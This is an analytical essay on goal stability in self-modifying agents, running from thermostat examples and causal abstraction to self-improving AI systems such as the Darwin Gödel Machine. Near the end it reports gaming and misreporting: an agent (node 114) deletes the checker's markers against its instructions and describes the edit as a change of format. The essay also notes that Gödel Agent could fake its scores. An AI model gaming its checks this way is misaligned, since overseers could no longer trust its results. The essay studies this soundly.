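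Some levels are valid only for certain interventions. An object's speed, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Setting all three at once corresponds to setting the two energies, but setting the mass alone corresponds to no intervention on the energies, because its effect on them depends on the speed and height. Beckers and Halpern get a valid abstraction by forbidding interventions on the mass alone. An engineer who studies a falling object can accept that restriction. But an agent that can modify itself carries out some of the interventions, so the permitted list must include every edit it could make. A description of its goal that works in every laboratory test may stop working after an edit the testers never tried.

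### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Researchers use causal abstraction to ask which algorithm a neural network has learned. They fit a map from the network's internal activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the activations that supposedly represents one variable from one run into the other, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

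Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that if a network solves a task, then any algorithm for the task matches it perfectly under some map. The theorem has four other assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are
- each layer's activations preserve all information about the input
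- each layer has some setting that yields any given output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second of these resembles Chalmers's record of all inputs. If no information about the input is lost, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from the input the value that any chosen variable should have.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the network must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, they matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the maps supplied the missing computation.

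The results limit what anyone can conclude about goals in such systems. Suppose an engineer retrains a network and wants to know whether it still chooses its moves using the same goal variable. If the engineer is free to fit a new, flexible map after retraining, some map will almost certainly fit, whatever the retraining did inside the network. Keeping the old map avoids this problem, but if retraining merely rearranged the neurons, the goal will appear to have changed under the old map when only its encoding is different.

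Restricting the maps helps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on this task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, which suggests that they reflected something the network had learned. Testing on new cases also helps, since a flexible map fitted to sentences with some names failed on sentences with other names. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself. Chalmers had met the same difficulty with Putnam's rock. Many people feel that the rock's groups of states are unnatural, but it is hard to find an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings.

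### Levels that run like software

One can restrict the level that the map produces instead of the map itself. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls a level software-like if it follows its own rules whatever its physical details. When a computer runs `c = a + b`, the value of c depends on a and b, not on which electrons carry them.

Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one. Rosas and colleagues give two tests, which they prove equivalent. One is about prediction. Knowing the past of X must give no more information about the future of Z than knowing the past of Z does:

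`I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)`

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The other test is about causes. Group together all the pasts of Z that lead to the same expectations about Z's future. Then do the same with the pasts of X, again looking only at Z's future. If the two groupings match, every difference that matters to Z is visible in Z. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject, explains that one can then control the system at the coarse level without knowing the details. For example, a programmer can change what a computer does by editing its code, without tracking the electrons.

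One of their case studies is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability, say one half. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the left-hand count falls with probability 0.375 and rises with probability 0.125, whichever 30 they are. The count is therefore a closed level under the probabilistic version of the definition above.

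Many levels pass these tests. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed levels of a system form a lattice, from the full detail at one end to a level with a single state at the other. In another of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. The walker's community is a closed level, and so is the size of that community. If the walker crosses from one community of 20 to another, its state changes at the community level but not at the level of sizes.

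One way to reduce the number of levels is to treat those that carry out the same computation as one. Two exact copies of a process then count as a single piece of software, and a level of pure noise doesn't count as a computation. But nested levels, such as a community and its size, can remain separate.

Their framework also assumes that a system's statistics stay constant over time, which may not hold for an agent that permanently rewrites itself. The condition that makes the gas count closed depends only on the probabilities of moving between states, so one can still check it for such an agent. But Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant groupings are difficult to estimate from data when the system is large.

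### Which levels are left

These restrictions rule out attributing a goal to a rock, treating a log as a stored target, and using a map that an engineer refits after every change. They also show when to distrust an ordinary level of description. The comparison below covers four candidates for the thermostat with the nightly edit.

| Level | Closed? | Verdict on the nightly edit |
|---|---|---|
| Current target, with the clock hidden | No | Goal changed |
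| Program text and room temperature, if the interpreter can vary | No | Goal changed |
| Program text and interpreter, with clock and temperature as inputs | Yes | Goal changed |
| Input-output behaviour, with the same inputs | Yes | Goal same |

The behaviour level is closed for any machine, because a function from histories to actions already covers what the machine will do after the next input. This thermostat's state at that level never changes, but the level isn't trivial, because it gives the right heater setting for every reading, which is all the tenant cares about. The level of text and interpreter also can't be dismissed, because the stored number sits in a separate part of the machine and altering it changes how the heater is controlled. Both levels therefore remain, and they disagree about whether the goal changed.

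Chalmers accepts this kind of plurality. Most systems implement several automata, and an observer may choose among them to suit a purpose, although whether the system implements a given automaton is an objective matter. (Whether one of these levels shows what the agent's goal really is requires a separate argument.)

Real levels are also rarely closed without exception, because memory fails and processors have faults. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends Beckers and Halpern's approach to imperfect matches, but small errors add up over a long run. If a level's rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, and the failures are independent, the chance that it holds for 1,000 steps is `0.999¹⁰⁰⁰`, or about 37 per cent. Such a level may be reliable enough for judging one rewrite but not for guaranteeing that a goal will survive a thousand rewrites.

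A verdict of "same goal" at a detailed level may not carry over to a coarser one, because an observer may attribute a goal to only one part of the machine. Verdicts of "same state" do carry over, since a machine whose detailed state hasn't changed can't have changed at a coarser level either. Suppose that at noon the thermostat rewrites its editing line, so that at nightfall it will store 30 instead of 25. The heating rule still has a target of 20, so a technician who takes that rule for the goal will find it unchanged. But the thermostat's response to a night reading of 27 degrees has already changed, and the tenant will notice the difference after dark.

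## Does an agent have goals apart from any chosen level?

The thermostat that edits its heating rule each night has two sound descriptions, and its goal changed under only one of them. One response is that a system has goals only relative to a description, so there is nothing further to find out. Another is that the thermostat has one real goal, so one of the descriptions must be wrong about it.

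### Four choices before anything counts as an agent

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue for the relative view. They start from a common definition, by which a system has agency if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

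They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. A more technical example, from Nan Jiang, is a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could include the random-number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. Even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

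The source of an action is just as hard to identify. A bird originates the flapping of its wings, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not originate its fall. Zachary Kenton and colleagues made this distinction precise in 2023 by looking for agents in causal models. But their method can find an agent when the model uses one plausible set of variables and none when it uses another.

Even a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Whether a policy is adaptive also depends on what the observer counts as adaptation. A policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change of output counts, but fixed if only a changed response to the same input counts.

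The paper calls its argument purely philosophical and leaves a formal definition of a frame to later work. Its conclusion is also broader than its premises. The conclusion covers every measurement of agency, but the claim about sources of action is only that cases with conflicting answers exist, and the other three claims cover "many" or "nearly all" systems. Agency requires all the conditions, so a system that failed one of them in every frame would lack agency in every frame. Excluding such systems requires a result about all systems, which the paper nearly has for adaptation.

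### A broken thermostat that never stops learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) set out to define an agent that never stops learning. They treat an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, whatever its mechanism. A basis is any non-empty set of such agents, and a learning rule picks a member of the basis after each history. They prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases do not contain the agent but can reproduce its behaviour exactly by switching between members.

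The broken thermostat shows how the proof works. Define two imaginary agents:

- A outputs 20 at even-numbered steps and 25 at odd-numbered ones.
- B outputs 25 at even-numbered steps and 20 at odd-numbered ones.

A learning rule that picks A at even steps and B at odd steps outputs 20 every time, as the thermostat does. The thermostat never settles into behaving like A or like B, so it is a continual learner relative to this basis. If we add the thermostat to the basis, it matches a member from the start, so it counts as having finished its search.

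The result shows that "adapting" needs a reference class and that some reference classes are unreasonable. This one counts an appliance that has only ever done one thing as a lifelong learner. The 2023 paper defends its definition by arguing that, in practice, designers choose a basis they can build, such as all the possible weights of a certain neural network, together with a workable learning rule. It therefore denies that the choice of basis is arbitrary, whereas the 2025 paper, which cites this theorem, calls the choice of each reference point arbitrary.

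The earlier position is easier to defend. In one experiment, Abel and colleagues placed two Q-learners in an environment that switched at random among ten problems, on average once every thousand steps. One learner kept a constant learning rate, and the other gradually reduced its rate to zero. The first kept searching among the policies that the learners' tables can express, and it earned more reward than the second, which stopped searching. Using those policies as the basis helps to explain the difference in reward, which a basis of imaginary agents like A and B would not.

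### What behaviour leaves open

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed the basic difficulty that a reward of zero for everything, like the utility function "always 1", is consistent with any behaviour.

One might hope to exclude such answers by preferring simple explanations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that this isn't enough if the agent may be irrational. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The same behaviour could come from a perfect planner that is rewarded for exactly those actions, a planner that always does the worst thing and has the opposite reward function, or a planner that ignores rewards altogether. These degenerate explanations are about as simple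 as any explanation can be, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour the sensible one. (The 2025 paper on frames cites their work as an example of using Occam's razor to narrow the options, but they argue that the razor is insufficient.)

Behavior alone may not show whether a rewrite changed an agent's goal. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on at 18 degrees. It may be aiming at 18 and working well, or aiming at 20 with a fault of two degrees. If it then rewrites itself to turn the heater on at 20, it has changed its goal on the first reading, but kept its goal and repaired a fault on the second. Temperature records from before and after the rewrite fit both readings.

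The philosopher Daniel Dennett would choose between descriptions by their usefulness for prediction. One can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance, and it applies to any system whose behavior can be predicted by treating it as a rational agent. He thought the pattern that allows the prediction was real, although one can see it only by adopting the stance, so he did not consider goals imaginary. But which description is useful depends on the task. The tenant predicts the nightly-edit thermostat best by attributing one fixed schedule to it, whereas a technician who plans to interrupt its editing line needs to know about the stored number.

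McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical version of the stance. An observer attributes to a system a belief about which environment it is in, and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if, in that environment, the system's behaviour gives it the best chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that every system has a permissible attribution, although it may be trivial, and most have many.

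They also prove that if an attribution fits a system now, an updated version of it will still fit after any further actions and observations. An observer can therefore always say that the system started with one purpose and has only been learning since. That isn't evidence that the purpose lasted, because other attributions will fit too. The guarantee can fail for systems with limited memory.

The update is odd because it assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. For example, a robot might want to press a hidden switch at least once but be unable to feel whether it has done so. If it has already pressed the switch, nothing it does now matters, so it should act as if it hasn't. An onlooker who updates in the ordinary way would allow for the possibility that it has. McGregor and colleagues show that one can also attribute a different set of beliefs and goals to the same robot, under which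 it updates in the ordinary way. The robot's behaviour therefore doesn't uniquely determine its beliefs or its goals.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces Dennett's question about prediction with a test of consistency. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its environment. Given a model of a machine and a POMDP, the test checks whether the machine's internal states encode beliefs about the hidden state and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. The result doesn't depend on who finds the interpretation useful, but someone still has to supply the model and the POMDP.

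### The designer's view and the user's view

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that whether a system is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to take into account. They count a system as an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level. "Adaptable" means that it can change the rules by which it acts.

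Suppose a thermostat learns when the tenants come home and adjusts its schedule to suit them. The tenants see only the schedule and the heating, so to them it appears to change its own rules. An engineer who can also see the learning algorithm sees one fixed rule working on a growing store of data, and so finds less adaptation than the tenants do.

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf applied this idea to responsibility in 2008. They asked whether a program that modifies itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They distinguish the user's level from the designer's, and imagine agents that act by looking up entries in a table. If the agent cannot modify its table, they hold the designer fully responsible, however independent the agent looks to a user. They argue that the designer keeps strong responsibility even if the agent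 can modify the whole table. On their view, a company whose thermostat learns to overheat houses can't excuse itself by saying that the machine seemed to the tenants to choose a new goal, because the company also had access to the designer's level.

### Looking for agency inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They also think that behaviour is a poor guide. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems that act alike may work quite differently inside. They propose looking at how a system transforms information, and sort systems into three classes:

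- Class I systems respond directly to the current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have memory, but their rule for combining it with new input is fixed.
- Class III systems change that rule in response to their own activity.

They hold that only Class III systems can have agency, although belonging to that class doesn't guarantee it. A Class III system responds to an input `Iₜ` with `Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ]` (plus noise), then updates its rule by `Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)`.

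This definition depends on where an observer draws the line between state and rule. If the observer treats the current rule as the state x, so that `xₜ = Tₜ`, the system follows a fixed instruction, "apply the stored transformation to the input, then update that transformation by G". The same system then fits the description of Class II.

Their examples raise the same problem. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. They put an ideal memristor in Class II because its internal variable changes but the equation governing that variable doesn't. A modified memristor goes in Class III because its sensitivity adjusts to its past activity, but that adjustment also follows fixed equations. Even thermostats appear in two classes. "Classical on/off" thermostats are in Class I, while "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch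 fully on or off, are in Class II.

Kagan and colleagues estimated how strongly each of the two memristors responded to its input over successive four-second windows. The ideal memristor's response settled down, while the modified one's kept changing. Anyone who repeats the test with the same window should get the same result, but Kagan and colleagues warn that too long a window would average the adaptation away. The difference is therefore an objective fact about the devices at a chosen time scale.

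*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise explains agency by causes inside the system rather than by the intentional stance, on the grounds that an account of agency should explain how an action begins. It acknowledges that this requires distinguishing the system from its environment, but does not try to explain how a system would draw that boundary for itself.

### Software and the machine that runs it

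In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) attributes this problem to a mistaken picture of software. People talk about a program as a mind that acts on the world through a computer, much as Descartes thought an immaterial mind acts through the body. Bennett writes this picture as `f₃(f₂(f₁))`, where f₁ is the software, f₂ its interpreter and f₃ the world. How well the software performs depends on its interpreter, as the thermostat example with the reversed interpreter shows, so a claim about the software alone is subjective.

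Bennett's main evidence is a result about AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Program length depends on the reference machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI perform very badly.

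A "dogmatic prior" can be constructed for any computable policy, such as leaving a heater off. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives zero reward forever. Let values range from 0 to 1, and let ε be a small number that measures how much weight the ordinary worlds keep. The agent expects at most `ε/(1 + ε)` from turning the heater on, which is about 0.09 if ε is 0.1. If it expects 0.3 from leaving the heater off, it will leave it off, even if turning it on would really bring 0.9. It never discovers its mistake, because the imagined world looks identical to the ordinary one as long as the heater stays off.

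This agent's goal is reward by construction, but its strange beliefs make it look to an onlooker as if its goal were to keep the heater off. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses the ordinary reference machine. If the reference machine is chosen to favor it, the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

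Bennett quotes these results accurately but concludes too much from them. The reference machine in the theorem sets the agent's initial beliefs. It is separate from the computer that runs AIXI, so moving the agent to a different computer would leave those beliefs unchanged. Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to those beliefs together with too little exploration. They point to another agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum with any reference machine, although it has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise reports that a bad prior can keep AIXI from acting well and that added exploration can help.

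*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) goes further and says Leike showed that any claim about AIXI's performance is "entirely subjective". Leike and Hutter apply that phrase to the intelligence score and a related notion of optimality. Other results still hold, including one that AIXI learns to predict how much reward its own policy will bring.

They also discuss whether some reference machine is the natural one, a question that resembles the search for a privileged level. One attempt to find a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another showed that none exists. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and a standard one can each simulate the other with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. The requirement also may not exclude much, since with ε at 0.1 the rigged machine needs at most four extra bits to simulate the ordinary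 one.

### A measure that still needs a vocabulary

Bennett instead proposes describing the agent as part of its environment and judging rules by their "weakness". A vocabulary is a finite set of distinctions that a body can register. A statement is a set of these distinctions that can all hold at once, and its completions are all the statements that contain it, including itself. The weakness of a rule is the number of its completions. An agent should adopt the weakest rule that fits its experience, because this leaves the most possibilities open.

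*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) says that weakness does not depend on a reference machine or an encoding. The evidence for choosing rules by weakness is fairly good. In simulations where some unseen conditions were more likely than others, the weakest rule was the best choice 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the shortest.

But weakness depends on the vocabulary. Suppose, for example, that a heating agent has learned that heating is right on a cold night and wrong on a warm day. The rules "heat when it is cold" and "heat at night" fit equally well. Adding one more distinction to the agent's vocabulary would let it detect either snow glare, which in this example occurs only on cold days, or fireflies, which occur only on warm nights.

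| Extra distinction | Completions of "cold" | Completions of "night" | Weakest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow glare | cold; cold + night; cold + snow glare | night; cold + night | Heat when it is cold |
| Fireflies | cold; cold + night | night; cold + night; night + fireflies | Heat at night |

The two agents have had the same experience and use the same principle, but they learn different rules and will treat a warm night differently. Removing the limit on vocabulary does not settle which rule they should learn. Suppose there are two kinds of cold day, two kinds of warm night, and one kind each of cold night and warm day. If the vocabulary contains every distinction between these six conditions, the two rules tie, because each applies in three of them.

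Bennett objects to measures of program length because a change of vocabulary can change what counts as short. The example shows that it can also change what counts as weak. Other papers by Bennett accept something close to this. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) renames weakness "freedom" and describes it as a quantity "in the chosen embodied language". *Is Complexity an Illusion?* says that all empirical measurement goes through some such layer. Within one vocabulary, weakness still has an advantage over program length because it doesn't depend on how a rule is written.

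Bennett could reply that nobody chooses an agent's vocabulary, because its body determines what it can register. That is a reasonable answer for an animal. But an agent that can modify itself can add a sensor or rewrite the code that interprets its sensors, which changes its vocabulary.

### What follows from relativity

Many ordinary properties are relative, so a frame-dependent property can still be a property of the system, though Kagan and colleagues fear it isn't. Salt dissolves in water but not in cooking oil, and both are facts about salt. Someone who just calls a substance "soluble" has left something out, but once they name the solvent, anyone can test the claim.

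*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to a layer, which includes a way of grouping detailed states and a limit on what actions are feasible. An agent is a stable object within that layer whose feasible actions affect what happens outside it. The investigator chooses the layer but does not choose whether it contains an agent.

Claims about goals work similarly. It is true that the nightly-edit thermostat changed its goal at the level of program and interpreter, and also true that it kept its goal at the level of behaviour. So a claim can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. The basis under which a broken thermostat counts as a learner shows that there can still be good and bad reasons for choosing a frame.

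Frame-dependence is a bigger problem for claims that name no frame. Two engineers may agree about every instruction that the thermostat executed and still disagree about whether "it kept its goal", because that claim doesn't specify a level of description. Such claims are also hard to refute. If a developer promises that an agent's goals will not change, but chooses the level only after a rewrite, there will nearly always be some level at which nothing changed, so the promise has content only if the developer names the level beforehand.

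The comparison with frames in physics is weaker than the term suggests. A physicist can convert a speed measured from a platform into a speed measured from a train, but there is no such general formula for goals. A verdict carries over from one level to another only under the conditions on maps between levels. This doesn't matter when the thermostat merely rewords its heating rule, because all three original observers agree that its goal stayed the same, and nobody needs to specify which of them they side with. That is the closest the thermostat comes to having a goal apart from any chosen level, but someone still chose which observers to consult.

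### The agent's own model of itself

So far, outside observers have chosen how to describe the agent. An agent that models itself must also draw a line between itself and the world, and one might think that its own line should settle the question.

Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, discusses Jenann Ismael's view that agents divide the world into the parts they can use for interventions and the parts they can't. On this view, an agent's abilities and limitations determine the division, while the underlying structure of the world is the same for everyone. If that is right, an agent's boundary isn't simply a convenience for whoever is studying it.

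*No Selves, No Consciousness* offers a formal version. It divides an agent's experiences into those the agent caused and those it only observed, and defines the agent's "first-order self" as the weakest statement that is part of every experience of the first kind and none of the second. A thermostat, for instance, might register that the heater came on both when it sent the command and when a tenant pressed the switch. If it can also register its own command signal, that signal's presence distinguishes the two cases. Bennett proves that if an agent can do better by treating what it causes differently from what it only observes, its internal state must mark the difference. Capable agents should therefore have some such boundary whether or not anyone observes them.

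The boundary still depends on the vocabulary. If the thermostat cannot register its command signal, it may be unable to distinguish the two kinds of experience, and then no statement qualifies as its self. An engineer also has to find the self-model inside the machine before using it, which means deciding what the machine's internal states represent. There may be more than one candidate, since a planner might represent itself as program text when it checks for corruption and as a policy when it compares futures.

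A self-model can also be wrong, because it may lack the causal connection that Maes requires. If a planner identifies its goal with a formula in memory, and someone replaces the interpreter that reads the formula, the planner may keep protecting the formula while it works towards something else.

The agent's own level does have a special use in predicting what the agent will protect. To predict whether the planner with the one-number heating routine will make its evening edit, one has to find out whether it treats that number as a tool or as its goal. The owner, who wants the bedroom at 25 degrees overnight, may have a different standard, and a planner that keeps the number at 20 will leave the bedroom five degrees too cold.

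## Which layers do current AI agents rewrite?

Many current AI agents consist of a large language model, which is a neural network that continues text, and an ordinary program that calls it. The agent's goal can be in the text the program gives the model, in the model's numerical weights, or in the program itself. The goal may also exist only in a test that the agent can't edit. Designers usually let the agent edit some of these and not others, so a claim that it kept its goal depends on which ones it could edit.

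### Four layers

Jiang Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving systems by the layer they edit. Self-Refine and Reflexion edit the prompt or context by having the model criticise its own answer in words and try again. SkillRL and AlphaApollo edit memory or skills by building libraries of reusable routines and tools. GENOME edits the weights by applying evolutionary operators to small sets of them. Other systems rewrite the scaffolding, the program that controls what the model reads and what happens to its output.

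| Layer | What changes | What runs it | Where the objective usually is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or context | Text that the model reads | The model | The request, in the same text |
| Memory or skills | Stored notes, routines and tools | The model, or a language such as Python | The task, and the test that decides what to keep |
| Weights | Numbers in the network | Software that evaluates the network | The score that selects between versions |
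| Scaffolding code | The program around the model | A language such as Python, with calls to the model | A benchmark outside the program |

They call code the most fundamental of the four layers, but the layers don't form a tower like Smith's, because the code calls the model and the model writes the code. The model also interprets every prompt, so new weights can change what an agent does with the instruction "keep the room at 20 degrees" even if the wording stays the same, much as the reversed interpreter changed the effect of the thermostat's rule.

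Whether self-improvement works can depend on the choice of model. STOP is a program that improves other programs and then takes itself as input. Xie (2026) notes in *Dalek* that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

In nearly all these systems, something outside the edited part checks whether an edit helped. One practical reason is that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and Self-Refine stops improving after a few rounds.

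### A program that patches itself while running

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, built an early system that rewrites its scaffolding in working memory, a technique programmers call monkey patching. They describe each step by

`πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)`, with `rₜ = U(E, πₜ)`

where π is the code that solves tasks, I is the code that makes improvements, g is the goal, and U scores π in the environment E. Both π and I have new versions on the left-hand side, but g and U do not, so the goal can't change in this model.

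The implementation is less strict. In the published algorithm, the agent may rewrite the routine that calls U and passes on the result. It could edit that routine to pass on a perfect score without changing U. The agent's instructions also grant it "full access to global variables, functions, and modules", so if the program keeps g in a global variable, the agent can overwrite it.

On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, the agent raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28.0 to 64.2 per cent. An unrestricted version reached 90.6 per cent. Yin and colleagues attribute that version's strong results mainly to its use of more powerful models on some tasks. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the agent failed six times to improve its use of the language model. It then replaced that code with an ordinary search algorithm and solved every puzzle. The new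 code made the agent a different program, but its aim, judged by the score, stayed the same and its results improved.

In 100 trials on MGSM, the agent's edits temporarily lowered performance in 92 and left it below its starting point in 14. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code.

Yin and colleagues rely on both levels. Their claim that the agent can improve itself "without any limitation" is about the code, since they leave fine-tuning the underlying model for future work. To show that the agent did improve, they rely on test questions and a scoring rule that stayed the same.

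### Selection by benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a fixed language model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system tests the resulting agent and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

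The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The useful changes included editing files more precisely, attempting a task repeatedly, and using the model again to choose the best attempt.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as an agent's changes to its own code, excluding changes to the archive and the selection rule. By that description, nearly every round produces a new machine. If the machine is instead the whole loop of model, code, archive and benchmark, it is a fixed search procedure with agents as its data, and its objective never changes. Their claim of self-improvement relies on the first description for "self" and the second for "improvement", because a score of 50 per cent is progress over 20 only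 if the benchmark stayed the same.

They also ran the evolved code with other language models, which amounts to changing its interpreter. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the two agents solved 23.0 and 33.0 per cent respectively. The evolved code was better with both models, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model ran it.

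### A perfect score without a cure

A separate experiment shows how a fixed objective can fail. The model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text instead of using the tool. Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 150 rounds with a new score meant to reduce this. The scaffolding inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran, and a checker searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool call.

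One agent, node 114, reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. It did this by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, rather than by stopping the model from inventing tool calls. The edit still logged each tool's name, input and result, but in a new format, and was described in a comment as a change of format. Someone reading the code could mistake it for a harmless rewording, but the checker depended on the wording, as Bob's program did when it compared files with Ann's.

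At the level of the whole loop, the objective stayed fixed and node 114 met it perfectly. Node 96 scored lower, at 1.67, but came closer to what the researchers wanted because it addressed part of the problem without removing the markers. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it.

### When the evaluator changes too

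Later systems made more of the loop editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which ranks an agent by the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the code that solves tasks and the code that writes modifications form one editable program. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that hyperagents developed lasting memory and ways of tracking their performance without being told to. It also reports that removing either self-improvement or open-ended exploration left almost no gain on two of the tasks.

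*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems with an editable modification procedure "fully open-ended". That label is too strong for Hyperagents, which inherits its exploration structure from the Darwin machine. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues point out that all these descendants of the Gödel machine still take their evaluation criterion from outside the system, and they present a system that makes the criterion internal.

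The Red Queen machine divides its search into epochs. During an epoch, a frozen evaluator, such as a program that reviews scientific papers, grades every agent. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and scores them against an "anchor", a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers with real accept or reject decisions. When the epoch ends, the evaluator that scores best on the anchor takes over. The system then erases every record that depended on the old evaluator, because it treats the old scores as measuring something different.

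To compare evaluators, it uses a cautious estimate of their accuracy:

`BB = the ε-quantile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)`

where S and F count successes and failures, and Beta is a probability distribution over the true success rate. With ε at 0.05, an evaluator that gets 8 of 10 cases right scores about 0.53, and one that gets 80 of 100 right scores about 0.73. A challenger can therefore win with the same observed accuracy if it has faced more cases.

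Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor. If every estimate is within η of Q, a replacement satisfies `Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η`. When estimates carry over from one epoch to the next, the total loss is also at most 2η, because each winner's estimate is at least as high as the last one's. If each epoch makes fresh estimates, the losses can add up, so five replacements with η = 0.01 could lower Q by as much as 0.1.

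For an agent that writes papers, the working objective is fixed within an epoch and changes when a new reviewer takes over. One level up, the anchor and the rule for choosing reviewers can stay the same throughout. But some runs also reward new reviewers for rejecting work their predecessors accepted, which changes that rule too. Only the program that organises and scores the search stays fixed in every run.

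In paper reviewing, the baseline reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. With the extra reward, the Red Queen search produced a reviewer that accepted both at similar rates but agreed with the human decisions less often, at 80 per cent. This corrected the objective if the aim was to hold all papers to one standard, but replaced it if the aim was to reproduce the human decisions.

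The code doesn't cleanly separate agent from evaluator either. In a run on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, 83 per cent of accepted edits changed code that the programmer and its reviewer share. These edits therefore changed both, although the reviewer in use stayed frozen until the epoch ended.

Iacob and colleagues base their mathematical guarantees on the epoch level and their claims of progress on fixed outside tests. Using GPT-6 Astra at low effort, their coding agent solved 82.1 per cent of DeepSWE tasks held out from the search, compared with 75.0 per cent for a baseline with fixed evaluation. No such test exists for paper-writing agents, so a panel of four fixed reviewers judged them after the search. On average, the panel accepted 40.5 per cent of papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8 per cent of the baseline's. The Red Queen search had by then used about five times as much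 computation as the baseline's, but an earlier Red Queen writer, found with a similar amount of computation to the baseline's, reached 38.8 per cent.

All four reviewers preferred the new writer, but their acceptance rates for its papers ranged from 5 to 86 per cent. Their reviews are therefore better evidence of the writer's improvement than of the quality of its papers.

### Edits that pay now and cost later

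Even if the objective never changes, an agent may edit itself into something that learns badly. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* divides a self-modifying learner into five parts:

- the algorithm, which determines how it updates from data
- the representation, or the set of predictors it can choose from
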